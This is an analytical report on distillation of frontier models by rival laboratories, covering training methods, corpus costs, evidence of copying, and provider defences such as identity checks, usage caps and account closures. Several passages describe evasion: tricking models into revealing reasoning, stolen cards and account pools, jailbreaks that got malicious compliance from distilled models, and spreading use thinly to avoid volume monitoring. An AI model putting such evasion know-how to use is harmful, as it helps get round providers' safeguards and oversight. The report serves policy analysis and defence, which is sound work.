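Training on text that another model wrote is called off-policy. During training, the student always continues from the teacher's words, even where it would have written something else. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and its training may not have included any examples that start from similar mistakes.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for imitation learning in 2010. If a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations its teacher would encounter, its total loss over a task of T steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as about T²ε. T is squared because an early mistake can spoil every step after it.

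Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and the student has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake at each one. If any mistake ruins the task, the student will finish about 36% of its tasks. If it learns to notice and fix four mistakes in five, it will finish about 82%. The teacher's sessions contain some corrections, but only of the teacher's own mistakes, which may be rarer than the student's and of a different kind.

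To learn from its own mistakes, the student model has to make attempts and get feedback on them, which is called on-policy training. The feedback can come from tests, a grader or a teacher model that rewrites failed attempts.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat imitation alone in almost every case, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. They could test the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and their largest teacher had 14 billion. Imitation might do better with a frontier model as the teacher.

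In the same study, imitation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that a model solved a problem at least once in many attempts, although reinforcement learning did more to raise the success rate on a single attempt. The loss functions may explain the difference. Cross-entropy becomes very large when the student gives a tiny probability to something the teacher often writes, so imitation spreads the student's probability over more of the teacher's methods, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the methods that work. For a problem that the student almost never solves, a little imitation may produce the occasional success that reinforcement learning needs.

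Laboratories often train models in repeated rounds. Javaheri and colleagues describe DeepSeek's published method as three rounds of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, where the improved model writes better examples for the next round. A laboratory with access to a stronger teacher model could use that model's outputs in place of some or all of those examples.

A laboratory using collected outputs in reinforcement learning would still need its own computing power. Interconnects notes that generating the student model's attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text can't replace those attempts. For eight attempts at each of a million tasks, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, the laboratory would have to generate 160 billion tokens itself. A small company with a large file of Claude's answers but few chips could fine-tune a useful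 model, but would struggle to do reinforcement learning.

### What a corpus costs

The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba are the largest disclosed collection. At 2,000 tokens each, the replies would total 302 billion tokens, about 15 times the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an openly documented model that Interconnects uses for comparison.

The table uses a price of $25 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6, which is one of the models that Alibaba targeted. The last column uses 5–10% of that price, which is what some resellers charge. The longer reply lengths match the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per reply that Interconnects assumed for the February campaigns.

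| Assumed tokens per reply | Total output | Cost at list price | Cost at 5–10% of list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 302 billion | $7.6 million | $380,000–$760,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $38 million | $1.9 million–$3.8 million |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $94 million | $4.7 million–$9.4 million |

These figures leave out the prompts, which can be long in coding sessions. At a list price of $5 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token prompt costs 5 cents, the same as a 2,000-token reply. Adding such a prompt to every exchange would double the figure in the first row to about $15 million, before any discount for repeated text.

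The laboratory also pays for outputs it throws away. If it kept only a tenth of the 302 billion tokens, it would have about 30 billion, still more than Olmo 3's set, but each million tokens kept would have cost $250 at list price.

Training on the collection could cost less than buying it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A student model that uses 30 billion parameters per token would need about 5.4 × 10²² operations to train once on 302 billion tokens. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, this would take about 38,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $75,000. Long texts, repeated passes and failed experiments would raise the cost.

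Stanford University's *AI Index* estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $78 million, and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. Current frontier models have probably cost more. At list price, the corpus in the first row would cost about a tenth as much as training GPT-4, but more than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. At resale prices, it would cost 1% or less of what GPT-4's training did.

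A laboratory would need more than $380,000 to build a frontier model. The corpus replaces some of the work of producing good examples, but the laboratory still has to pay for the student's original training, its reinforcement learning and its researchers. Interconnects describes APIs mainly as a way for Chinese laboratories to get more computing power when they have money but can't buy enough chips. A company in that position could easily afford the official price, so making resold access more expensive would probably do less to stop it than repeatedly cutting off its accounts.

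## Judging how much capability has been copied

A laboratory can collect millions of a rival's outputs and gain little from them. The strongest accusation against Chinese developers is that they owe their progress to copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI make this accusation when they call distillation the core of those companies' strategy. It is true of a particular model only if the developer collected another model's outputs, trained on them, gained a lot from the training and had no other way to improve as quickly. Providers' logs are good evidence of collection, despite the problems of attribution, but the evidence for the other three conditions is much weaker.

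### Whether the outputs went into training

A provider can see the requests sent to its model but not the training run that uses the outputs. It may still learn about the run if the distiller also uses the model as an engineering assistant. Alibaba and SenseTime both used Claude this way, so their conversations could have revealed where the outputs went. Anthropic does not say whether this is how it knows that Claude's reasoning went into three generations of Qwen.

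The most direct evidence is a developer's own account. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Xidian University, who worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that their model improved greatly. This establishes that one small project used another model's answers to improve its own, though the teacher model was old. The hand corrections must also have contributed to the improvement.

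Some Chinese models call themselves Claude. This is a reason to investigate copying but not proof of it, although many people treat it as proof. Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a student model trained to predict a teacher's text learns groups of words that often occur together, including the teacher's name. But there are other explanations. The reply may have come from Claude itself, since Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. A coding tool's hidden instructions may also have told the model that it was Claude.

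An investigator can rule out both by downloading the model's weights and asking the question with no other instructions. If the model still answers "Claude", it has probably learned from Claude's text, but that text could have come from public web pages or a shared dataset. A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled from Claude, because a distiller can replace the teacher's name throughout a training file in seconds.

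*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* tries to measure how closely models resemble each other by looking for contradictions in how they describe their own identity and for similarities between their answers. Most well-known models, open and closed, scored high, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Base models scored higher than fine-tuned ones. Developers use most distilled answers during fine-tuning, so some of the resemblance probably comes from AI-written text in the base models' training data.

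The Jamestown Foundation reports that Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 came at or near the top of a ranking of this kind. It treats the ranking as support for US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the government has found watermarks from US models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to its model's outputs, and finding one in a student model could identify the teacher. General resemblance can't identify the teacher, so the ranking adds little support for Bessent's claim. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how the government looked for the watermarks and how often its method wrongly flags a model that wasn't trained on watermarked outputs.

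### Why volume is a poor measure of the gain

Accusers usually give the number of exchanges, because that is what a provider can count. Lambert called quantity a crude measure in Interconnects in February 2026. He expected the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic then attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

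The number of exchanges alone does not justify that conclusion either. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the other two laboratories. At that length, 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models requires around 4 billion. If the exchanges were worked solutions, they could have been quite useful. But in many of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade may take only a few tokens.

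CNAS overstates the size of the February campaigns relative to R1's fine-tuning set. It says that the campaigns' tokens, even when divided among the three laboratories, would exceed the whole set "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion for R1. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than R1's set.

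Later figures do not show a clear link between the volume of exchanges and model quality. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July 2026, but Moonshot released the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a set of British government hacking tests. The comparison is rough, because the counts include only the traffic that Anthropic detected and some of the exchanges had nothing to do with training. Still, it is some reason not to rank laboratories' gains by the size of their campaigns.

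### What controlled experiments have found

To measure how much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs, a researcher has to train it on them and compare it with a similar model trained without them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an influential early study, found that the gain was mostly in style. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills that the training data covered only thinly.

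Student models in 2023 copied mainly short chat answers, while today's can learn from long reasoning traces and coding sessions. Today's students also start from much better base models, and Chinese laboratories now have very strong ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model would improve a student more than collecting more imitation data.

By 2025 the results were much better. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 8 correct answers (27%) to 15 (50%). The training probably taught the model to work for longer and check its steps, using mathematics it had already learned, because so few examples can hardly have taught it much new mathematics.

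DeepSeek did a larger experiment when it released R1. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It also tried reinforcement learning alone on one of the models. The table combines its results, most of which Epoch AI reproduces, with Muennighoff and colleagues' scores for the untrained student. GPQA Diamond has four-option graduate-level science questions, so guessing would score about 25%.

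| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before this training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same size, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| The same size, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

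The first row is only an approximate baseline, because Muennighoff and colleagues tested a version already trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started from the base model. From that baseline, distillation closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The choice of test also matters when comparing distillation with reinforcement learning. The two methods are less than 3 points apart on MATH-500 but more than 25 points apart on AIME.

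Alibaba's QwQ-32B suggests that a laboratory with enough computing power can replace much of what distillation provides, though perhaps not all of it. DeepSeek's result had made distillation look far better than reinforcement learning for a student of this size. Six weeks later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which was built on the same base model but trained with much more reinforcement learning. It scored 79.5% on AIME, beating the distilled model and almost matching R1. Alibaba said it began from a "cold-start" checkpoint, a model that had already learned from some example answers, but did not say who or what wrote them.

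More recent experiments have looked at programming. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes training a pretrained Claude model on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and testing it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The student model solved 402 problems (80.4%) when it learned from Opus's full reasoning and 359 (71.8%) when it learned from summaries of the reasoning, so training on the full reasoning led to about 30% fewer failures. The difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of problems, though scores can also vary between training runs.

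These two scores measure how much a distiller loses when the provider hides the full reasoning, but not how much it gains from distillation, because both students learned from Opus. To measure that gain, Anthropic would need a baseline score from the same pretrained model without training on any of Opus's outputs. This baseline could exaggerate the gain, because a model that has never learned to use coding tools may solve almost nothing, and any training would then look very effective. The best baseline would be the same model after its developer had trained it as well as possible without Opus, at a similar cost.

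An outsider might also gain less than Anthropic's student did. Two models from one company probably share much of their original training data and divide text into tokens in the same way, so the student would already work much like the teacher and have less to unlearn. *s1* and the R1 experiments show that reasoning can transfer between companies' models. However, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a set of experiments on fine-tuning with another model's outputs, found that students can also pick up habits that make them worse. When the training data marked two modes, the student got worse in only one, so it had kept its original ability but was not using it in that mode. A laboratory might recover this ability with further training.

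Anthropic's student also learned from genuine, complete records. An outsider may have to work with reasoning that it tricked the model into revealing, mixed with answers from other models that a reseller substituted. OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries has the same limitations if the student was one of OpenAI's own models. But if an outsider's model is weaker, it has more to learn and might gain more points from the same data.

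Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation saves overall. It notes that Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth of the tokens. Other improvements contributed to this, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another clue is that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's small models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

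From such evidence, Epoch AI guesses that a laboratory would have to spend several times as much on computing without distillation, but probably not ten times as much. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) also found that small distilled models perform better than ordinary ones for the computing they use. Small models gain the most from distillation because they can learn from much stronger models, while a laboratory close to the frontier has less left to copy.

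### Whether Chinese developers could have done without it

The US agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they don't estimate either saving. Anthropic argued in February that the accused laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a September report, it added that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but the report did not include the scores.

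CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market are putting effort into these campaigns, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns did not pay off. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a great deal. At resale prices, the largest disclosed collection might have cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and about $9 million. A company that spends far more than that on computing would be sensible to buy the outputs even if they saved it only a few weeks.

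Better evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation comes from inside China. CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher who urged the country's AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. CNAS also notes that China's industry for buying training data from human experts is less developed, and suggests that developers may depend on distilled data instead.

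*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, treats the same fact as a purchasing decision rather than the weakness CNAS takes it to be. American laboratories pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories, like Zyphra itself, get similar material from American models because it is cheaper, but China has plenty of experts they could hire. Either explanation could account for a shortage of expert data, and the best way to find out which is right would be to see how quickly a Chinese data industry grew if access to American models became difficult.

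The essay also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good start and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning. Its main example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. According to the original R1 paper, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, not far below R1's 79.8%. Its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, but it showed that a laboratory can build a reasoning model without another company's reasoning traces. The example is imperfect because the base model's training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

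Lambert agrees that the gains from distillation come mainly from early fine-tuning and thinks they are shrinking as laboratories do more reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is most useful when a laboratory moves into a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American models were far ahead. Even there, a laboratory with a set of good answers still faces a long process of filtering, further training and testing.

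He also doubts the agencies' claim that Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3, because of when the two models appeared. Lambert says that the leading open projects have struggled to replace their existing teachers with stronger models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. A laboratory cut off from Claude might therefore do nearly as well with an open-weight teacher. But if that teacher's developer had distilled Claude, the laboratory would still depend on Claude indirectly. CNAS warns that gains can spread from one Chinese developer to another in this way.

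The accused companies also do a great deal of their own work. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they were only copying. Anthropic still spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two companies combined. If distillation made a laboratory's computing four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

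Training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the distilled data, would show how much capability has been copied, according to CNAS. But analysts have neither the model nor the data, and a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but this may be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese developers put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

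Anthropic's new defences may have created a natural experiment in how much Chinese developers depend on Claude. Anthropic reported in October that, according to early evidence, the defences had reduced the data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90–99%. If Chinese developers depend heavily on new data from Claude, their models should start to fall further behind in 2027. Chip shortages could also cause a slowdown, and developers could delay one by using data they have already collected or other models as teachers. If they still keep pace for another year or so, it will be hard to argue that Claude's outputs were essential.

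### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only hacking, and sets open-weight models from any country against the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

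NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in the same month, makes the gap look much larger. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used tests that included turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The two findings are compatible because, if the leading models improve quickly, a model only six months behind can have less than half their score.

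Moonshot has since partly caught up. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest. Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

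Simple copying doesn't easily explain this result. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, and said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil the model. Unless Moonshot distilled Mythos 5 undetected, it reached that model's level on these tests without learning from it. Moonshot could have learned related skills from Opus or from other companies' models, or developed them with its own reinforcement learning, but we can't tell which from the matching scores.

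A steady lag of several months does not show that a laboratory has copied another's model. A distiller would tend to stay behind because it has to wait for each new model before copying it, but a laboratory with less computing power would also stay behind, even if it copied nothing.

Estimates of the gap also depend on who chooses the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks and shows that the choice among such benchmarks changes the estimate. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of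 Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

A student model can outperform its teacher. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. A developer accused of distilling another company's model therefore can't prove its innocence by showing that its own model scores higher on a test.

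### Whether distilled models lack safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely" to keep the teacher's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. This is true by definition for a provider's filters, account checks and monitoring, which are separate from the model, so a student cannot learn them from the model's answers. But refusals are outputs, so a student could learn them if the distiller left them in the training data.

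Fine-tuning can also weaken the student's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on harmless examples could make it more likely to answer harmful requests. A developer can repair much of this damage with its own safety training. The finished model's behaviour therefore depends on both the distillation and what the developer did afterwards.

Anthropic's October article makes the narrower claim that developers have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to the models' abilities. Outsiders can test this claim. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused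 none of the hacking tasks, even without a jailbreak, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

These are serious findings about two of the accused companies' models, but they do not cover every kind of misuse. A model that helps to attack a simulated network might still refuse to help with a biological weapon. The findings also do not show that distillation caused the problem, since a laboratory that built its model entirely by itself could also skip safety training. To establish the cause, a tester would need to compare these models with a similar one whose developer had not distilled another company's model.

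Open release creates a separate risk, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. How dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro is depends on what it can do and how easily people can misuse it. Knowing whether Moonshot distilled Claude helps in deciding who is responsible and whether better defences at Anthropic would have prevented the problem.

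### A checklist for a new accusation

- Does the accuser name the teacher, the student and the dates, and was the teacher available before the student's training ended?
- What did the exchanges contain? A million worked solutions could teach a student far more than a million grades, and ordinary coding help may teach it nothing.
- What connects the outputs to the training run? Look for training files, the developer's own documents or a watermark. A model that calls itself Claude is only a lead.
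- How large was the gain, and compared with what? The fairest comparison is with the same model after the best training its developer could have done without the outputs.
- Does the gain appear on tests that neither side chose?
- Could the developer have used an open-weight teacher, paid human experts or done more reinforcement learning, and how much longer would that have taken?
- If the accusation is about safety, has anyone independent tested the released model and compared it with an open-weight model that did not come from distillation?

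## Verifying customers, limiting use and closing accounts

A provider rarely learns how much a rival has gained from its outputs, but it still has to decide whom to admit, how much each account may use and when to close an account. Each control hinders some kinds of resale and inconveniences some honest customers. The table lists the controls in the order they apply to an account.

| Control | Resale it mainly hinders | Cost to honest customers | How failure shows |
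|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up checks | Accounts opened in bulk for trial credit | Extra steps, and refusals on shared networks | Many new accounts spend their free credit and then go quiet |
| Payment checks | Stolen cards and unpaid bills | Declined cards, especially abroad | Banks reverse charges weeks later |
| Proof of identity | Accounts in false names | Handing over documents | Verified accounts turn up in pools |
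| Ownership and location rules | Sales to barred companies and countries | Refusal of harmless firms | A small foreign company has a laboratory's workload |
| Limits for new accounts | Newly opened pools | Slower launches | Crowds of accounts sit just under the limit, and old accounts gain value |
| Monitoring | Shared subscriptions and stolen credentials | False alarms and closer scrutiny | Victims report thefts before the provider notices |
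| Suspension | Every unauthorised kind | Lost work when the provider makes a mistake | The same traffic returns on new accounts |
| Appeal | None, since it exists to correct mistakes | Time spent proving innocence | Customers win in public after losing in private |

### Sign-up and payment

At sign-up, a provider may know only a customer's email address, phone number and network address, and account merchants can supply all of these in bulk. Light checks still help against people who collect $5 trial credits, because adding $1 to the cost of each account offsets a fifth of the credit's value.

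Special programmes deserve much closer checks than trial accounts. A startup award of $100,000, the most that Anthropic offers, is worth as much as 20,000 trial credits. A provider can reasonably spend an hour on each startup application, but not on each trial account. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Tighter checks are hardest on students and new companies, which have the shortest records to show. A provider could ease the burden by releasing credit in instalments, giving a startup more once its use matches the product it described.

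A successful payment is weak evidence of who the customer is. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen credit cards among the methods distillers used, and Lenhard describes merchants who sell virtual cards designed to pass American and European billing checks. Charging new customers in advance prevents unpaid bills, but the payments can still be reversed.

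Providers can also limit how many paid accounts share one card or device. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in early November, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). An operator then has to find more cards and devices, but a parent who pays for the whole family's subscriptions might also reach the limit.

### Proof of identity

Account verification can also require documents, which Anthropic requests selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a customer may see a request when trying to use certain capabilities or during a routine integrity check. An individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic had not specified which uses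 would trigger a check, so a business can't easily predict which of its staff will have to show ID.

OpenAI may also require verification before a customer can use particular models, features or programmes. Its *API Organization Verification* distinguishes a business check, which covers details such as the organisation's legal name and address, from an identity check on a person. Some products require both.

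The scheme was narrower when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the ID had to come from a country where OpenAI supported its API. Outlook Business, in *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models*, added that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

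A limit on reusing identity documents may hinder account pools more than the identity check itself. If an operator had to replace 500 accounts a day and verify each one, a 90-day limit would mean it needed 45,000 different IDs before it could reuse the first. Suppliers sell ways to pass identity checks, but the limit stops an operator from using one identity for hundreds of accounts.

Identity checks do little to stop subscription sharing, because a subscriber who rents out a login can pass with a genuine passport. They don't stop the use of stolen credentials, since the victim has already passed the check, and they may make verified accounts more attractive to thieves.

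### Ownership and location

A provider can refuse to serve a company even if it passes an identity check. Anthropic's ban on entities more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

The result of the 50% test can depend on how indirect ownership is counted. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm, which owns 60% of a German one. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is below the threshold. Checking each step separately finds a majority owner each time, so the German firm would count as Chinese-owned. US sanctions rules use the second method, while Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" could support either. A company whose Chinese investors own 40% and choose its managers would be below the threshold under both methods.

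The ownership test can also cover companies that few people would suspect of distillation. As worded, it seems to include Volvo Cars, the Swedish carmaker, because China's Geely owns most of it. Anthropic's main argument is that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, and this applies to such a firm whatever it uses Claude for. A provider worried only about distillation would have less reason to refuse it.

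A shell company that conceals its owner can pass verification with genuine registration papers. The provider can ask who ultimately owns the company and who pays its bills, then compare the answers with how the company uses the model. For example, the provider would have reason to question a consultancy with four employees and no public product that sends a million programming tasks a week.

Location checks have a similar weakness, because the provider sees the relay's network address instead of the user's. They work better against customers who have not tried to hide their location. Google publishes a list of places where its Gemini API is available, and mainland China has not been on it. Location can also matter where access is lawful and permitted, because subscriptions cost less in some countries. Users told 机器之心 that a wave of OpenAI bans in November had hit accounts from Turkey, the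 Philippines and Egypt. A reseller may buy a subscription in one of these countries for someone elsewhere, but local customers pay the same low price, so the price alone does not identify a reseller.

Cloud platforms usually hold the records of customers who use models through them. Amazon has asked first-time users of Anthropic's models on Bedrock to describe their intended use, and it can compare their answers with later traffic. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, require intermediaries that offer access to its models to get approval. OpenAI could approve only intermediaries that check their own customers.

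### Limits for new accounts

According to Google's documentation in 2025, Gemini API customers had to spend more than $250 and wait 30 days after a successful payment to reach the second paid tier, which had higher rate limits. An operator who wanted higher limits had to keep each account open and paid for during that time. The same wait applied to an honest company with a product to launch the following week. Raising the company's limits early if it verified its business would solve most of its problem.

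An account's age can also determine which features it may use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes stricter rules on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which for several models apply only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. The same date applies to accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, so a distiller can't avoid the rules by opening a new account on one of those platforms.

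Exempting older customers from the rules keeps their software working but makes old accounts worth more to resellers. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the rules to every API account, including older ones.

### What caps and closures do to the price of an exchange

A cap on each account's daily use alone doesn't limit the total a distiller can collect, because the distiller can open more accounts. Suppose a distiller wants 3 million exchanges a day, about the peak that Anthropic reported for Alibaba. If the provider caps each account at 200 exchanges a day, the distiller needs 15,000 accounts. If the provider halves the cap, the distiller needs 30,000.

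More accounts cost more money, however. If an account costs A dollars, makes r exchanges a day and lasts T days, the account cost of each exchange is:

c = A / (r × T)

The next table uses an account price of $20. This price, the cap and the lifetimes are illustrative, and the results leave out any separate charge for tokens.

| How long an account lasts | Exchanges before closure | New accounts needed per day | Account cost per exchange |
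|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6,000 | 500 | One third of a cent |
| 7 days | 1,400 | About 2,140 | 1.4 cents |
| 1 day | 200 | 15,000 | 10 cents |
| 2 hours, with use spread evenly over the day | About 17 | 180,000 | $1.20 |
| 2 hours, with the daily allowance used at once | 200 | 15,000 | 10 cents |

For comparison, a 2,000-token reply costs 5 cents at Opus 4.6's list price. An account that lasts a month adds almost nothing to that, while one that lasts two hours can make each exchange cost many times more. Anthropic attributed a total of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. To collect that many, the distiller would spend about $500,000 on accounts if each lasted 30 days, and $181 million, or $1.20 per exchange, if each lasted two hours. In the two-hour case it would also have to find 180,000 new accounts every day, which may be harder than paying for them.

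In the formula, halving the cap has the same effect as halving an account's life. But a lower cap restricts every honest customer, whereas faster closures hurt only those whose accounts the provider closes by mistake. The provider also has far more room to shorten lifetimes than to lower the cap. Cutting lifetimes from 30 days to two hours multiplies the cost by 360. For the same increase, a cap would have to limit each account to about one exchange every two days.

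The last row of the table shows a weakness in daily caps. An operator who expects to lose an account within two hours will use all 200 exchanges immediately and pay 10 cents for each. An hourly cap of eight would bring the cost back to about $1.25 per exchange, but a programmer with a coding tool could exceed it in a few minutes. The provider could apply the hourly cap only in an account's first days, or lift it for customers who verify their identity.

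The price of an account matters as much as its lifetime. If an account costs $1, even the $1.20 figure falls to 6 cents. Payment and identity checks raise this price, so they are useful even when a determined seller can get past them. A reseller can also recover part of the price from its ordinary customers, so the distiller may pay less than the formula gives.

The variables to watch are therefore the cost of a replacement account and the number of exchanges it completes before closure. Caps help reduce that number, and they also limit the damage before anyone responds. Lenhard describes attackers who send floods of requests to run up a provider's costs, with no plan to sell anything. A low initial cap would limit the costs they could run up through each account.

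### Monitoring use

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for use out of proportion to a subscription, maximum use from a new account, and enterprise-scale throughput. In each case, the account is used more heavily than the provider would expect from that kind of customer.

Unusually heavy use of a subscription often means that several people share it, but one programmer who leaves several coding agents running overnight can use as much as a group. To distinguish the two cases, the provider could check whether the account switches between unrelated projects or is active from several places at once.

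A new business usually tries a few requests, fixes its software and increases its use over days or weeks. An operator has a reason to use a new account as heavily as possible from the start, because it may be closed. Heavy early use is therefore a warning sign, but a company moving a working product from another provider can also show this pattern. The company can usually name the product and show that it existed before the account did, which would be much harder for an operator with 500 new accounts.

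Whether enterprise-scale throughput is suspicious depends on who the customer claims to be. An account that sends 100 requests a minute around the clock makes 144,000 a day, which might be normal for an airline's chatbot but not for a freelance translator. The provider can make this comparison only if it asked about the customer's business at sign-up and kept the answer.

All three signals depend on volume, so a distiller can avoid them by using each account lightly. That takes more accounts and raises the cost per exchange, which is a partial success for the provider. But if a distiller can get accounts cheaply, volume monitoring may miss the campaign entirely, as it probably would have in the case OpenAI disclosed in September.

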